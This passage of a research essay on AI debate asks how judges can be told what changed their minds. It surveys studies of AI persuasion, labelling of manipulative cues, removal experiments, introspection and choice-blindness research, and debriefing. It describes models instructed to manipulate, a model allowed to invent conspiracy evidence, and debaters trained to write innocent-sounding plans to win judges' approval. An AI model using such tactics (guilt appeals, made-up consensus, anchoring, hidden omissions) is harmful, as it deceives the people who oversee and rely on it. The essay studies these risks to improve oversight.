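- false urgency or scarcity

The list of eight doesn't include anchoring or cherry-picking, so an explanation based on it would not show that a debater mentioned the number 90 just before the rating or left out half the surveys.

The definitions also fit moral debate badly. An appeal to fear has to exaggerate or invent a danger, but an appeal to guilt only has to make people feel that they have acted wrongly or caused harm, even by doing nothing. A sound argument that the judge has neglected their mother would therefore count as a manipulative cue. This matters more in moral debates than in a conversation about railway funding, because moral arguments are often about what the listener has done. A list of manipulative cues for moral debates would have to leave out appeals to deserved guilt, but the two sides disagree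 about what guilt is deserved.

### How far readers agree on the labels

Akbulut and colleagues used a language model to find and label the cues. On clear examples that experts had labelled, the model was right 94.8% of the time. On a harder set of replies that an earlier version of the labeller had flagged, it matched human readers only 57.3% of the time. Experts also labelled a small sample of the hard cases. Their agreement with the model, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), was 0.15, and their agreement with lay readers was −0.046. The model agreed with the experts more than the lay readers did, but its agreement was still close to chance.

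Other researchers have had somewhat better results. In *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026), two trained annotators rated manipulation in 17 conversations from 1 to 5. They gave the same rating only 35.3% of the time, but alpha was 0.61, so many of their disagreements must have been small. The annotators for *CogManip* (2026) used the scale so differently that the researchers had to standardise each person's scores. Human and model scores for 1,680 dialogues then correlated at 0.459, so one set of scores accounts for about a fifth of the variation in the other. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025), a study of players' messages in a board game, found moderate agreement between models and experts and less between crowd workers and experts. Apologies and compliments were easy to label. Smith and colleagues also found that labelling an AI adviser's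 tactics from the text alone was unreliable.

Labels like these are reliable enough for picking out passages to investigate, but not for telling a judge as fact that the debater used a manipulative tactic.

### Whether the tactics moved anyone

Even a correct label does not show that the tactic worked. DeepMind's evaluation, with 10,101 participants, is the largest test of this so far. It consisted of nine studies, one each on public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

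Participants first gave their view on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether private schools should lose a tax break. Two-thirds of them then discussed it with Gemini 3 Pro for at least five exchanges. The model had a hidden goal of moving the person towards one side. For half of these participants, its instructions were to use manipulative cues. For the other half, its instructions didn't mention the cues and prohibited deceiving people or inventing misinformation. The remaining third of participants read cards that favoured one side. Afterwards everyone gave their view again and could act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their bonus.

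The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, where they had checked the labeller. The table gives the results for policy. "Strengthened" means people whose view was neutral or already on the favoured side moved at least halfway to the end of the scale. "Changed sides" gives the odds that people who began on the other side crossed the midpoint, compared with the odds for people who read cards.

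| Condition | Replies with at least one cue | Strengthened their view | Odds of changing sides, relative to cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model told to use cues | 30.3% | 56% | 2.10 |
| Model given only the goal | 8.8% | 55% | 1.83 |
| Cards | – | 47% | 1 |

The model used manipulative cues in more than three times as many replies when its instructions asked for them, yet it was hardly more persuasive. Both versions beat the cards on most measures, and they did not differ significantly from each other on any policy outcome. In finance and health, the model instructed to manipulate did better on some measures. In health, its odds of getting people to change sides were 1.42 times those of the cards, compared with 0.79 times for the other version. It is unclear whether the cues caused this, because nobody counted them in those conversations. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that how often a model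 uses manipulative cues does not consistently predict how much it influences people.

People were less likely to move toward the model's position in conversations where it appealed to guilt or fear, while othering and casting doubt on the person's environment were associated with more belief change. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. A person's resistance may also prompt the model's appeals to guilt, in which case it would explain both the appeals and the small change in belief.

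Other recent work also finds tactics that are common but seem to do little. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, found that sycophancy was frequent but was not associated with changes of opinion. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) scored messages for appeals to logic, emotion and authority. Appeals to authority were associated with slightly less belief change, both in their own sample of 32 people and in 750 debates from an earlier study. Appeals to logic and emotion had no clear association with belief change in either dataset.

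An auditor who reads the transcript, labels the question about the mother an appeal to guilt and tells the judge that guilt raised their rating is therefore guessing. The guilt may have had no effect, or it may have made the judge hold more firmly to their original view.

### Plans and accusations

The debater may know things that the transcript doesn't show. It may have left out the unhelpful surveys on purpose, or, like the candidate Jones in Gorin's example, it may doubt the text it quotes. Designers could require each debater to write down its plan before speaking and show it to the judge afterwards.

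But what a persuader planned to do may not be what worked. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that in 71% of conversations, human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the other person's values or open questions than on facts. Those conversations were no more persuasive than the ones that relied mainly on information.

An AI debater may not have a plan in this sense. It can learn in training to bring up mothers without representing anywhere that this works through guilt. Its written plan would then be another guess at why mentioning them works. And if its reward depends on the judge's approval, training will favour plans that sound innocent.

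*Spilling the Beans* (2025) trains models on two-turn examples in which a model gives a wrong answer to a factual question and then, when asked whether it told the truth, admits that it did not. These examples work as training data because the researchers know the right answers. Debate designers have no comparable record of why a debater chose a passage, but they could create one by secretly instructing a debater to use a particular tactic in some practice debates. They could then train it to report the instruction when asked.

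The opponent is another possible source. El-Sayed and colleagues suggest that AI debaters could flag manipulative behaviour in other systems. An opponent that has prepared the same subject can notice missing surveys and prove the omission by producing them, but it cannot prove that the omission changed the judge's mind. It also benefits whenever the judge refuses to endorse the change, so it has an incentive to object to the passage about inconsistent views as strongly as to the question about the mother.

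### Removing a passage

To find out what a passage did, researchers can remove it and show the rest to comparable people. Costello and colleagues did this with whole kinds of content. In their ordinary conversations with the AI, belief in the conspiracy theory fell by an average of 10.9 points out of 100. When the AI was instructed to persuade without facts or arguments, belief fell by only 3.8 points. None of their other changes in that experiment made a detectable difference: halving the length of the replies, presenting the exchange as a debate, telling participants that the AI would try to change their minds, or instructing the AI to inform people rather than persuade them. The AI instructed to inform also did much less to build rapport, so most of the rapport in the ordinary conversations probably didn't contribute to the change in belief.

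The experiment had two limitations that any removal study is likely to share. When told to avoid facts, the AI also left out sources and precise claims and added stories, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of any one element. With about 130 people in most conditions, the researchers could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points.

Researchers can apply the same method to the passages of a single debate. Suppose they recruit people who start near 40 on the claim that grown children owe their parents care, divide them at random into four groups, and give each group a different version of the transcript. "Argument" is the passage about inconsistent views, and "Guilt passage" is the one about the mother, including the remark about thoughtful people. The numbers are invented.

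| Version | Mean belief change |
|---|---|
| Both passages | 30 |
| Argument only | 20 |
| Guilt passage only | 10 |
| Neither | 4 |

The 4 points in the last row come from the rest of the debate, which leaves 26 for the two passages. How to divide them depends on the order in which one imagines adding the passages:

- **Argument first:** the argument raises the change from 4 to 20, which is 16 points. The guilt passage then raises it from 20 to 30, which is 10.
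- **Guilt passage first:** the guilt passage raises it from 4 to 10, which is 6 points. The argument then raises it from 10 to 30, which is 20.

Averaging over the two orders gives the argument (16 + 20) / 2 = 18 points and the guilt passage (6 + 10) / 2 = 8, for a total of 26. This average is the Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a joint result among those who produced it. *Token Noise and the Illusion of Preference* (2024) uses it to divide credit for a language model's answer among the parts of its prompt.

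The guilt passage is worth 6 points alone and 10 alongside the argument, so 4 of the 26 points arise only when people read both. Perhaps guilt makes them take the argument more seriously. The Shapley value splits these 4 points evenly, which is a fair way to divide the credit but doesn't show how the passages worked together. An item's Shapley value can also differ greatly from the effect of removing that item from the full text. In the study of prompts, removing a single price or travel time from a complete question about flights changed the model's answer by several times that item's Shapley value. The Shapley value was smaller because it also averages over versions with few other words, in which a price means little.

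The simpler figure is probably better for an explanation. "People who read the debate without this passage moved 10 points less" is easy to understand, and it also measures how much the debater gained by including the passage. The Shapley value is more useful when the shares have to add up to the total.

If the opponent replied to the question about the mother, removing the question leaves a reply that makes no sense, so the researchers have to remove both, and the result then applies to the whole exchange. The judges in the experiment also read a fixed transcript, while the original judge may have taken part. This difference may matter less than it seems, since in a second experiment by Costello and colleagues, a single tailored message from the AI had about 79% of the effect of a full conversation.

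The number of judges needed is a bigger obstacle. Each extra passage doubles the number of versions, so testing ten passages requires 1,024 versions. If people's belief changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, researchers need about 100 judges per version for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference, and about 600 for a 4-point difference. They could test a few suspicious passages in a sample of debates, but not every passage in every training debate.

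Simulated judges could be a much cheaper substitute for people if they responded as people do. Moore and colleagues had a language model rate how human the listeners' side of a conversation seemed, from 0 to 100. Real people scored 80.0, and ordinary language models playing the listener scored 64.7. A simulator that tracks a network of related beliefs scored 81.3. However, its designers set in advance how strongly each simulated person responds to logic, emotion and authority. If researchers used it to find out whether guilt moves people, the results would partly reflect the designers' assumptions.

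*How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) found another difference between real and simulated listeners. It located where persuasion succeeds in a conversation using probes, which are simple classifiers that read a language model's internal activity as it processes the text. That point came around the middle of conversations between people, but in the last turn or two of synthetic ones.

### From a group to one judge

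Removing the guilt passage lowers the average change by 10 points. This could be because every judge moved 10 points less without it, or because one judge in three moved 30 points less and the others were unaffected. In the second case, it would be false to tell any judge "the guilt passage moved you by 10 points."

The second case may be closer to real debates. Moore and colleagues asked 84 people for their belief after each message from an AI persuader. An average over all 84 would describe hardly anyone, because their beliefs followed two patterns. In one group, 44 people barely changed their belief, while the other 40 changed theirs a good deal early on and then went part of the way back.

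More data about other people cannot fully solve this. To know what the guilt passage did to Omar, researchers would have to see how he responded to the same debate without it, but he can hear the debate for the first time only once. They can get a better estimate by choosing readers who resemble him, such as people who also seldom call their mothers. They can also ask the judge for a rating after every speech. If Omar's rating jumped after the speech about his mother, the argument two speeches earlier is a less likely cause. However, arguments can take time to have an effect, and repeated questions may change how people listen.

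The judge's own account can then be checked against the other evidence. If Omar says that the guilt moved him, his rating jumped at that speech, and similar people moved less without it, he can be told with some confidence that the guilt changed his mind. If these three pieces of evidence disagree, he should be told that they disagree.

### How an accurate explanation can mislead

Suppose two comparable groups of judges read different explanations of the same passage. One group reads that the debater "made you feel guilty", and the other reads that the debater "got you to think about your mother's life". If 30% of the first group endorse the passage and 70% of the second do, their answers depend more on the explanation's wording than on the passage. Designers can test any explanation this way. One remedy is to quote the passage, state its measured effect, and avoid verbs such as "exploit"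 and "help".

Plain wording can also make an influence seem more acceptable than it should. "The debater mentioned the number 90 before you gave your rating" is accurate, and few people would object to it unless they also learned that hearing a number pulls ratings towards it. An explanation has to include how an influence works, even though some influences sound bad when described properly.

An explanation can also be too detailed. An account of Ruth's debate could cover sentence length, word choice, the search through her earlier answers and the reward scheme, but she would probably skim it and remember whichever item sounded most sinister. A workable rule would be to include only what could reasonably change whether a judge approves. Under that rule, the account would mention the missing surveys but not sentence length. It should include false claims even if their effect was too small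 to measure.

Finally, an explanation can name a tactic that was present but had no effect. Suppose the debater praised the judge's thoughtful answers, but removing the praise made no difference to comparable readers. If the explanation mentions the flattery but not this result, the judge may refuse to endorse a change that the argument produced, and the debater loses its reward for the argument. DeepMind's researchers count an attempt at manipulation as harmful even when it fails, which is a reason to penalize the flattery separately, but not to let the judge believe that it changed their mind.

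For the judge in the running example, an explanation that avoids these mistakes might read:

> The debater asked when you last called your mother and described how she must spend her evenings. It also said that all thoughtful people agree, which it had made up. Guilt and the wish to agree with others can raise a rating whether or not the claim is true. People who started near 40 and read the debate without these sentences moved 10 points less on average. The sentences may have affected you more, less or not at all.

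The account of the argument would follow in the same form. Adam could dispute even this version by arguing that the question about his mother did more than cause guilt.

### Who should write the explanation

A neutral auditor, whether a person or another AI model, gains nothing from the judge's answer. It can arrange the removal experiments and use the same format for both debaters. But an auditor that has only the transcript will not notice surveys that the debater never mentioned. Its incentives also stay neutral only as long as its training does, because rewarding it for explanations that judges find satisfying would teach it to persuade them.

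The opposing debater is the most likely to find what the other side hid, but it is also the least likely to describe a fair argument fairly. If it alone wrote the explanation of what changed the judge's mind, it would make every change look as bad as possible. Judges would too often refuse to endorse how their minds were changed, and debaters would learn that good arguments bring little reward.

If both debaters write, each can correct the other's exaggerations. The accused debater can point out that its argument was sound, and the accuser can produce the missing surveys. But this puts the judge back in a debate, where rhetoric can shift verdicts.

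This second debate has an advantage over the first, because experiments can check part of it. They can't show whether children owe their parents care, but they can show whether people who started near 40 moved less without the guilt passage. Designers could ask both debaters to predict the result, run the experiment for a random sample of debates, and reward accurate predictions. A debater that blamed every sentence of its opponent's speech would then lose more than it gained. The same check would work for an auditor.

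Dividing the work therefore looks better than leaving the account to any one party. The debaters would nominate passages, falsehoods and omissions for the account, with evidence. The auditor would check them, add any measured effects, and write the account in a fixed form. When the debaters dispute the wording, as they might over Adam's guilt, the auditor could show each version to half of a group of comparable judges. If the endorsement rate differs much between the halves, the judge should see both versions.

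## Whether judges can tell what moved them

Removal experiments show how a passage affects people on average, but they cannot show how it affected a particular judge. Asking the judge may not settle this, because people often can't report what changed their minds, as psychologists have found in almost fifty years of testing.

### Plausible reasons

In the best-known experiment, shoppers chose the best of four pairs of nylon stockings without knowing that all four were identical. They picked the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost. None gave position as a reason, and they instead described differences that did not exist.

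Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, used this and many other results to argue that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked for a reason, people look for a plausible cause of the judgment, much as an outsider would. Their answer is right when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible, and tends to be wrong otherwise.

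An older experiment described in the same paper shows how people can mistake a plausible reason for the real one. The psychologist Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone holding one to reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. The hardest solution was to fasten a weight to one cord and swing it. When people got stuck, Maier casually set a cord swinging, and they typically had the answer within 45 seconds. Fewer than a third mentioned this hint, even under persistent questioning. Maier first showed some people a weight twirling on a cord, a hint he had found to be useless. All of them credited the useless hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped.

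A debater could benefit from the same mistake. If she makes a respectable argument and also mentions the number 90 just before the rating, the judge will probably credit the argument, whichever of the two affected the rating. These errors would not cancel out over many debates, because they all favor debaters who pair a hidden influence with a good argument.

People may also reject a true account when they hear it. In another experiment that Nisbett and Wilson describe, volunteers took electric shocks of increasing strength. Some had first swallowed a dummy pill, which the researchers said would cause palpitations and trembling hands. These volunteers tolerated four times as much current as the others, presumably because they blamed the pill for what they felt. Only 3 of 12 said they had made that connection. When the experimenter explained the theory, people typically found it interesting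 and thought it was probably true of many others, but not of themselves. A judge who reads that guilt raised their rating could easily think the same about that explanation.

Philosophers still dispute what the stocking experiment shows. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that sceptics confuse a decision process with its psychological causes, and mistake reasoning about a decision, or looking back on it, for introspection. On this view, a shopper might accurately report how she compared the pairs without knowing why the last one looked best. People may also remember more about their choices than they first report. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites work by Claire Petitmengin suggesting that people have such memories but need mental effort to recall them.

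These are good objections to distrusting introspection in general, but they give less support to the endorsement test. The test asks the judge to approve of what the debater did that caused them to change their mind, and the shopper didn't know what caused their own choice.

### Reversed moral opinions

Nisbett and Wilson had to infer that people's reasons were wrong. Choice blindness experiments make such errors easier to establish. Researchers secretly swap a person's answer and then ask for reasons, so anyone who explains the swapped answer is explaining a choice they never made.

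Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, did this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people walking through a park to rate 12 statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated statements of general principle, such as whether an action that might harm the innocent can be permissible. The others rated statements about issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

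Participants then turned back to the first page, read three of their answers aloud and explained them. By then a glued slip carrying some of the statements had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing the opposite statements underneath but leaving the ratings in place. Someone who had agreed that the state should forbid mass surveillance of email now appeared to agree that the state should permit it. The trick reversed two of the three answers, and the experimenter summed up each one ("so you do agree that...") to prevent misunderstandings.

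Participants corrected only about 47% of the reversals, even counting cases where they said afterwards that something had felt wrong, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. Those who noticed usually assumed that they had misread the statement or marked the wrong end of the scale.

Three raters who did not know the original answers then read transcripts of the explanations. At least once, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original view so clearly that all three raters agreed on it. People with extreme reversed ratings also argued more strongly than people with mild ones.

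People with more extreme ratings were more likely to catch a reversal, but even at the very ends of the scale, participants missed 31% of reversals. People who considered their moral convictions strong were no more likely to catch one, and age, gender and time spent on the survey made no difference either. Politically active people were better at catching reversals on current issues than on general principles.

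Some participants may have noticed the swap and been too polite to object, though Hall and colleagues tried to make correction easy and report that people who miss such swaps seem genuinely surprised to learn of the trick. In *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, Sauerland, Sagana and colleagues (2014) found no link between noticing swaps and need for approval among 87 German teenagers. They also tested whether people notice more swaps when they care about the choice. Teenagers who believed that their headmaster would consider their answers when buying new classroom chairs noticed a swapped chair 11% of the time, compared with 10% for those who were merely comparing chairs.

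Detection rates depend a lot on when and how researchers ask. In that study, more than half of each group said afterwards that they had noticed the swap. Taya and colleagues repeated the original experiment, in which people choose the more attractive of two faces, with 32 people in Singapore. Participants pointed out 17% of the swaps at the time. By the end, 75% of participants had reported a problem with the task, though some of these reports may have been guesses. Even those who caught one swap often missed later ones.

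The largest experiment took place online before Argentina's 2015 presidential election. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, showed 2,472 people four of their own answers to political questions, two of which the researchers had moved just across the midpoint of the scale. People let 55% of the moved answers stand, but their average confidence in those answers was 74 out of 100, compared with 80 for untouched answers at a similar point on the scale. Confidence ratings can therefore reveal some doubts that people do not express when they can only keep or change an answer.

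### Whether swapped opinions last

If people were only being polite, their old opinions should return as soon as the experimenter is gone. *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén et al., 2018) reports two experiments that tested this, with 140 and 232 people. Participants marked their agreement with political statements on a tablet, which then moved two of their answers across the midpoint of the scale. Half of the participants only had to read their answers aloud, while the rest also had to explain them. Everyone rated the same statements again on paper a few minutes later, and once more after about a week.

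Participants accepted about half of the moved answers, and their later ratings shifted towards the answers they had accepted. Adding up the estimates from the pooled experiments gives an average shift, for people who had only read the answer out, of about 20 points out of 100 after a few minutes and 10 after a week. For people who had also argued for it, the shift was about 30 points and then 20. In the second experiment, 47% of the accepted answers were still on the wrong side of the midpoint a week later, compared with 17% of the answers the tablet had not moved.

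This is weak evidence that giving reasons for an opinion makes it stick, because the comparison leaves out people who corrected the swap. The group that had to explain its answers corrected about 10 percentage points more of the swaps, so the people left in that group may have held weaker views to begin with. Across all the swapped answers, corrected or not, asking for reasons made no significant difference in either experiment. People who argued longer for an accepted answer didn't shift further either.

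People caught more swaps if they were confident, held extreme opinions, or scored well on a short test of whether they check their first intuition. Self-rated political involvement did not predict how many swaps they caught.

Other studies show limits to the effect. The preferences that Taya and colleagues shifted had returned to normal after about two weeks, although that study used faces and only 25 people remained at the end. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered people's answers to a survey on Swedish election issues. Participants noticed at most 22% of the changes, and some then changed how they intended to vote. Rieznik and colleagues could not repeat this in Argentina. None of the 56 people they interviewed face to face switched candidates. Online, 5% did, compared with 4% of a control group whose answers had not been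 altered. Some people explained that they strongly disliked the other party or that the questions had missed what mattered to them.

So a person's opinion on a single issue can change without changing a commitment that seems to depend on it. A judge's rating of one claim about grown children and their parents is more like an opinion on a single issue than like such a commitment.

### Swapped choices between AI responses

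*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to the work that produces training data for language models. Fifty people recruited online each chose the better answer in 20 pairs from an AI assistant. On half of the trials, the next page showed only the chosen answer and asked why they had preferred it. Four times per person, the page instead showed the answer they had rejected, under the heading "You selected this response as the better one."

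Participants noticed 18 of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 people noticed none. Wu sorted the justifications by which answer they described.

| The justification | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Pointed out the swap | 18 | "This is not the answer I selected" |
| Described the answer on the page | 42 | Praise for a list of steps that only this answer contained |
| Described the answer originally chosen | 69 | Praise for details about Columbus that only this answer contained |
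| Could have described either | 71 | "Good response. I like it" |

One participant chose an answer that connected the name Lucifer with the planet Venus. The page then showed an answer claiming that Lucifer is a planet, and the participant praised it for being specific and accurate.

The 91% figure overstates how thoroughly people were fooled. Only 21% of the justifications clearly defended the wrong answer. A third still described the right one, either because people retained something of their original choice or because they wrote from memory and hardly looked at the page. Nine people who hadn't objected to any swap at the time later described the trick in a questionnaire.

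The sample is also small. Wu gives a 95% confidence interval of 86% to 94%, but that interval treats the 200 swaps as independent, although each person contributed four, so the real uncertainty is probably larger. Language models did most of the sorting, with manual checks. Many pairs may have been close calls, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time. People are probably more likely to miss a swap when they don't much care which answer is better.

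Wu then gave fifteen language models a similar task. Each model chose between two answers and explained its choice. Wu's next message treated the other answer as the model's choice and asked what made it stronger. Nine models went along with this in at most 1.5% of cases, and the other six did so in 4% to 33%. The models had an advantage over the human participants because their first reply was still in the conversation. When that reply gave only the letter of the chosen answer, with no explanation, four models accepted the false description significantly more often. DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%.

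Pressure worked much better than calm misdescription. When Wu described the choice correctly but said that the other answer was much better and that the model should reconsider, the median model gave in 91% of the time. (This figure covers thirteen models, because a coding error spoiled the condition for two others.) The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may behave differently. But a model judge that correctly reports its earlier rating may still abandon it under pressure from a debater.

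The last part of the study concerns reward models, which learn to score answers from human comparisons and then supply the reward in training. Wu trained two small ones on about 160,000 comparisons, with up to half of the labels reversed. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers halved when 16% of the labels were wrong for the smaller model and when 33% were wrong for the larger. The usual quality check, how often the model ranks a pair correctly, showed little sign of the problem. With 10% of the labels wrong, the smaller model's accuracy fell by less than one percentage point.

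Errors in close calls did far more damage than the same number of errors in clear cases. With half the labels wrong, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 answers worked no better than picking at random, even though its scores for the picks kept rising.

The first and last parts of the study are connected only indirectly. In ordinary data collection nobody swaps the answers, so the label records what the person chose and isn't wrong just because that person would have missed a swap. The connection is the weaker claim that people's preferences between such answers may have been unstable from the start.

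### What a sincere justification is worth

These percentages are not error rates for the endorsement test. In that test, judges get a correct explanation of what a debater did and say whether they approve, and nobody swaps their answers. A person can fail to notice a switched page and still recognise a guilt trip when someone describes it.

The experiments show that a fluent and sincere justification is weak evidence of what caused a belief. Johansson and colleagues (2006), in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*, compared the reasons people gave for their real choices with the reasons they gave for swapped ones, and found very few differences. Wu found no difference in the length of the reasons or in the time people took to write them. If judges would defend a rating of 70 equally well whether they had been influenced by an argument or by the number 90, reading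 their defence does not help anyone tell which influenced them.

Judges may still know something about what moved them that others don't. Researchers could measure how much by asking people who have only read the transcript to guess which passage moved the judges, then comparing both groups' answers with the results of removal experiments. If the outsiders do as well as the judges, the judges are probably relying on the same general ideas about persuasion, as Nisbett and Wilson supposed. Designers could then leave the judges' own accounts out of the explanation with little loss.

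### Misremembered opinions

Judges can be wrong about whether their minds changed at all, not just about what changed them. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 experiment in which Goethals and Reckman asked high school students for their views on 30 social issues, including the busing of pupils to integrate schools. A week or two later, the students discussed busing in groups of three who had all supported it or all opposed it. A fourth student, secretly working for the researchers, argued the other side with well-prepared points.

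The students' views changed a lot, and most of those who had supported busing ended up against it. The researchers then asked the students to recall their original answers and warned that they would check the students' accuracy. Students in a control group remembered their answers well, but those who had supported busing before the discussion recalled, on average, that they had opposed it. No student said the discussion had changed their position, though most said it had made them more aware of the issues or supported what they already thought.

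An experiment by Bem and McConnell in 1970 had a similar result without an opponent. People wrote an essay against their own view, changed their minds, and then reported that they had held the new opinion a week earlier. Swapped answers can distort memory too. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, participants accepted some swapped answers and later misremembered 68% of them in the direction of the swap. They misreported 19% of their untouched answers.

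The busing study is old, but it is closer to AI debate than any experiment with swapped answers, because the students changed their minds while listening to someone determined to win. A judge in the same position might honestly say "I always thought that children owe their parents care." This judge would see no sense in being asked whether they approve of how the debater changed their mind, and might say yes because they see nothing to object to.

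### Records and false explanations

Before the debate, judges should write down their rating, confidence and main reasons, so that the record can correct faulty memories later. The reasons help to show what the debate contributed. If a judge had already written that people who expect care in old age ought to provide it, a debater who makes that argument has added little. Writing reasons down may make judges less likely to change their minds, an effect researchers can measure by letting some judges skip this step.

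Judges should see this record after the debate, before they answer the endorsement question. If a judge reads that they rated the claim at 40 and wrote that sacrifices nobody asked for create no debts, they can no longer assume they always thought otherwise.

But the swap experiments show that people often accept a false record and then defend it. Designers therefore have to keep the record where neither debater can alter it, and let judges dispute it. Designers also have to check debaters' claims about the judge. The passage about inconsistent views is a fair argument only if the judge really held both views. If the debater had made one up, the judge might well have accepted it and reasoned from it.

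Researchers should also show judges some deliberately false explanations, for which Maier's useless hint is a precedent. Suppose removal experiments found that praising the judge's thoughtful answers had no effect. In a small share of debates, researchers would still tell judges that the praise raised their rating, then ask whether this fits what happened to them and whether they endorse it.

The results would show how reliably a judge's agreement indicates that an explanation is accurate. Suppose that half of all explanations are accurate and that judges accept 75% of those. An accepted explanation then has a 56% chance of being accurate if judges also accept 60% of the false ones, and an 83% chance if they accept 15% of them.

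Removal experiments measure average effects, so the praise might still have moved this particular judge. Researchers can be certain an explanation is false if it describes a sentence the debater never spoke, but judges could reject it just by remembering the debate, without knowing what moved them. It would be sensible to use both kinds of explanation.

Judges should know in advance that some explanations may be false, and learn afterwards which ones were. Their answers to the false ones should not affect any debater's reward. The warning will make some judges doubt true explanations, and a judge who catches one false explanation will probably look harder for the next, as the participants in Singapore did. Each judge should therefore see very few false explanations.

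The test can still work even if judges accept false explanations as readily as true ones. They would be judging a tactic from its description, much as an outsider would, and their verdict could be useful as long as the description is right. But they would not catch the auditor's mistakes. A debater could lose its reward because of guilt that did not influence the judge, or keep it even though the number 90 did.

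## Whether learning about an influence undoes it

Piotr, one of the judges in the invented debate about parents, went back from 70 to 40 once he learned that the debater had made up the claim that all thoughtful people agreed. A real judge might read the same explanation, object to the remark and stay at 70. The endorsement test can handle this in principle, because it measures whether judges endorse the influence, not whether they still believe the claim. But a judge who still holds the belief has a motive to think well of whatever produced it, and a judge who leaves with a belief they feel cheated into has a fair complaint against the people running the test. So it matters how often people give up a belief when they learn where it came from. In experiments on AI persuasion, the results of telling people about the influence have ranged from no reversal at all to moving them back past their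 original view.

### Explanations after the fact

The least encouraging result comes from two experiments on writing tools, which Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Dolan (2026) describes them in *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*. In total, 2,582 people wrote short essays on public issues, some with an autocomplete tool that the researchers had set to favour one side. The tool suggested phrases of about 24 words as people typed, and pressing tab added them to the essay.

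In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who used the biased tool ended up nearly half a point closer to the side it was biased towards than those who wrote unaided. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of the suggestions shifted. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded the views of 1,097 people weeks in advance and then had them write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. Warning some people about the bias before the task did not reduce the shift, and neither did debriefing others straight after it.

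Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write* that they told people "to be careful, that the AI is going to be (or was) biased". Most people who used the tool thought it was reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Someone who believes the tool didn't influence them can accept that it was biased and still see nothing in their own opinion to correct.

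Psychologists found something similar long before AI. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Lee Ross, Mark Lepper and Michael Hubbard asked people to tell real suicide notes from fake ones, and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. Even after learning that the scores were invented, people given high scores rated their ability higher than people given low scores did. In *Perseverance of Social Theories* (1980), Craig Anderson, Lepper and Ross used two made-up case histories to suggest to some people that risk-takers make good firefighters, and to others that they make bad ones. People kept the belief after learning that the cases were fictitious, apparently in part because they had thought of reasons for it that did not depend on the cases.

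In the 1975 paper, people's mistaken views of their own ability generally disappeared when the debrief explained how impressions outlast their evidence, as well as revealing that the scores were false. In an endorsement test, the judge could likewise be told that guilt can raise a rating whether or not the claim is true, and also that such a rise often remains after people learn its cause. It is unknown whether this would work for a moral opinion, which has much more supporting it than a view about one's skill at judging suicide notes.

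In a shopping experiment, giving people a fuller account of the influence produced a small reversal. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to receive, most of them with help from an AI model. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the model was told to push these books, 61.2% of people chose one, compared with 22.4% of those who used an ordinary search page with sponsored books at the top. Participants then chose between keeping their book and taking a dollar. After learning which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, they made that choice again.

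Among people who had talked to a persuasive model, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points. Only 30% to 39% of each group had kept it initially, so this is a net loss of about one in seven of those who had. Salvi and colleagues conclude that people largely stood by their choices. But someone can resent a sales pitch and still want the book, and nobody asked the participants whether they minded the pitch.

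### A correction that worked

Much larger reversals are possible. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans, who each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. GPT-4o then argued for or against it. In the first experiment, the researchers used a version without its usual safeguards and allowed it to invent evidence. Belief in the theory rose by 13.7 points out of 100 among people who heard the case for it, and fell by 12.1 among people who heard the case against. In the second experiment, the standard model raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points, when it argued for the theory.

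In the first experiment, people rated the arguments of the model that misled them at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the model that argued against the theory. They also found the misleading model more collaborative, said it gave them more new information and considered it no more biased. Costello and colleagues suggest that it seemed friendlier because it supported a theory people already found partly credible. The Transmitter describes a separate study of flattering models, in which participants often called a model "objective" or "fair" when it merely echoed their own views. All these ratings came from people who did not yet know what the model was doing, so anyone running an endorsement test has to explain the influence before asking for approval.

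Everyone who had heard the AI argue for a conspiracy theory then read that it might have misled them, and answered questions to confirm that they understood this. They then talked to a second AI model, which had the transcript of the first conversation and the persuader's instructions, and had to correct each false claim in detail. In the first experiment, belief fell by 17.7 points, to about 6 points below its level before the first conversation.

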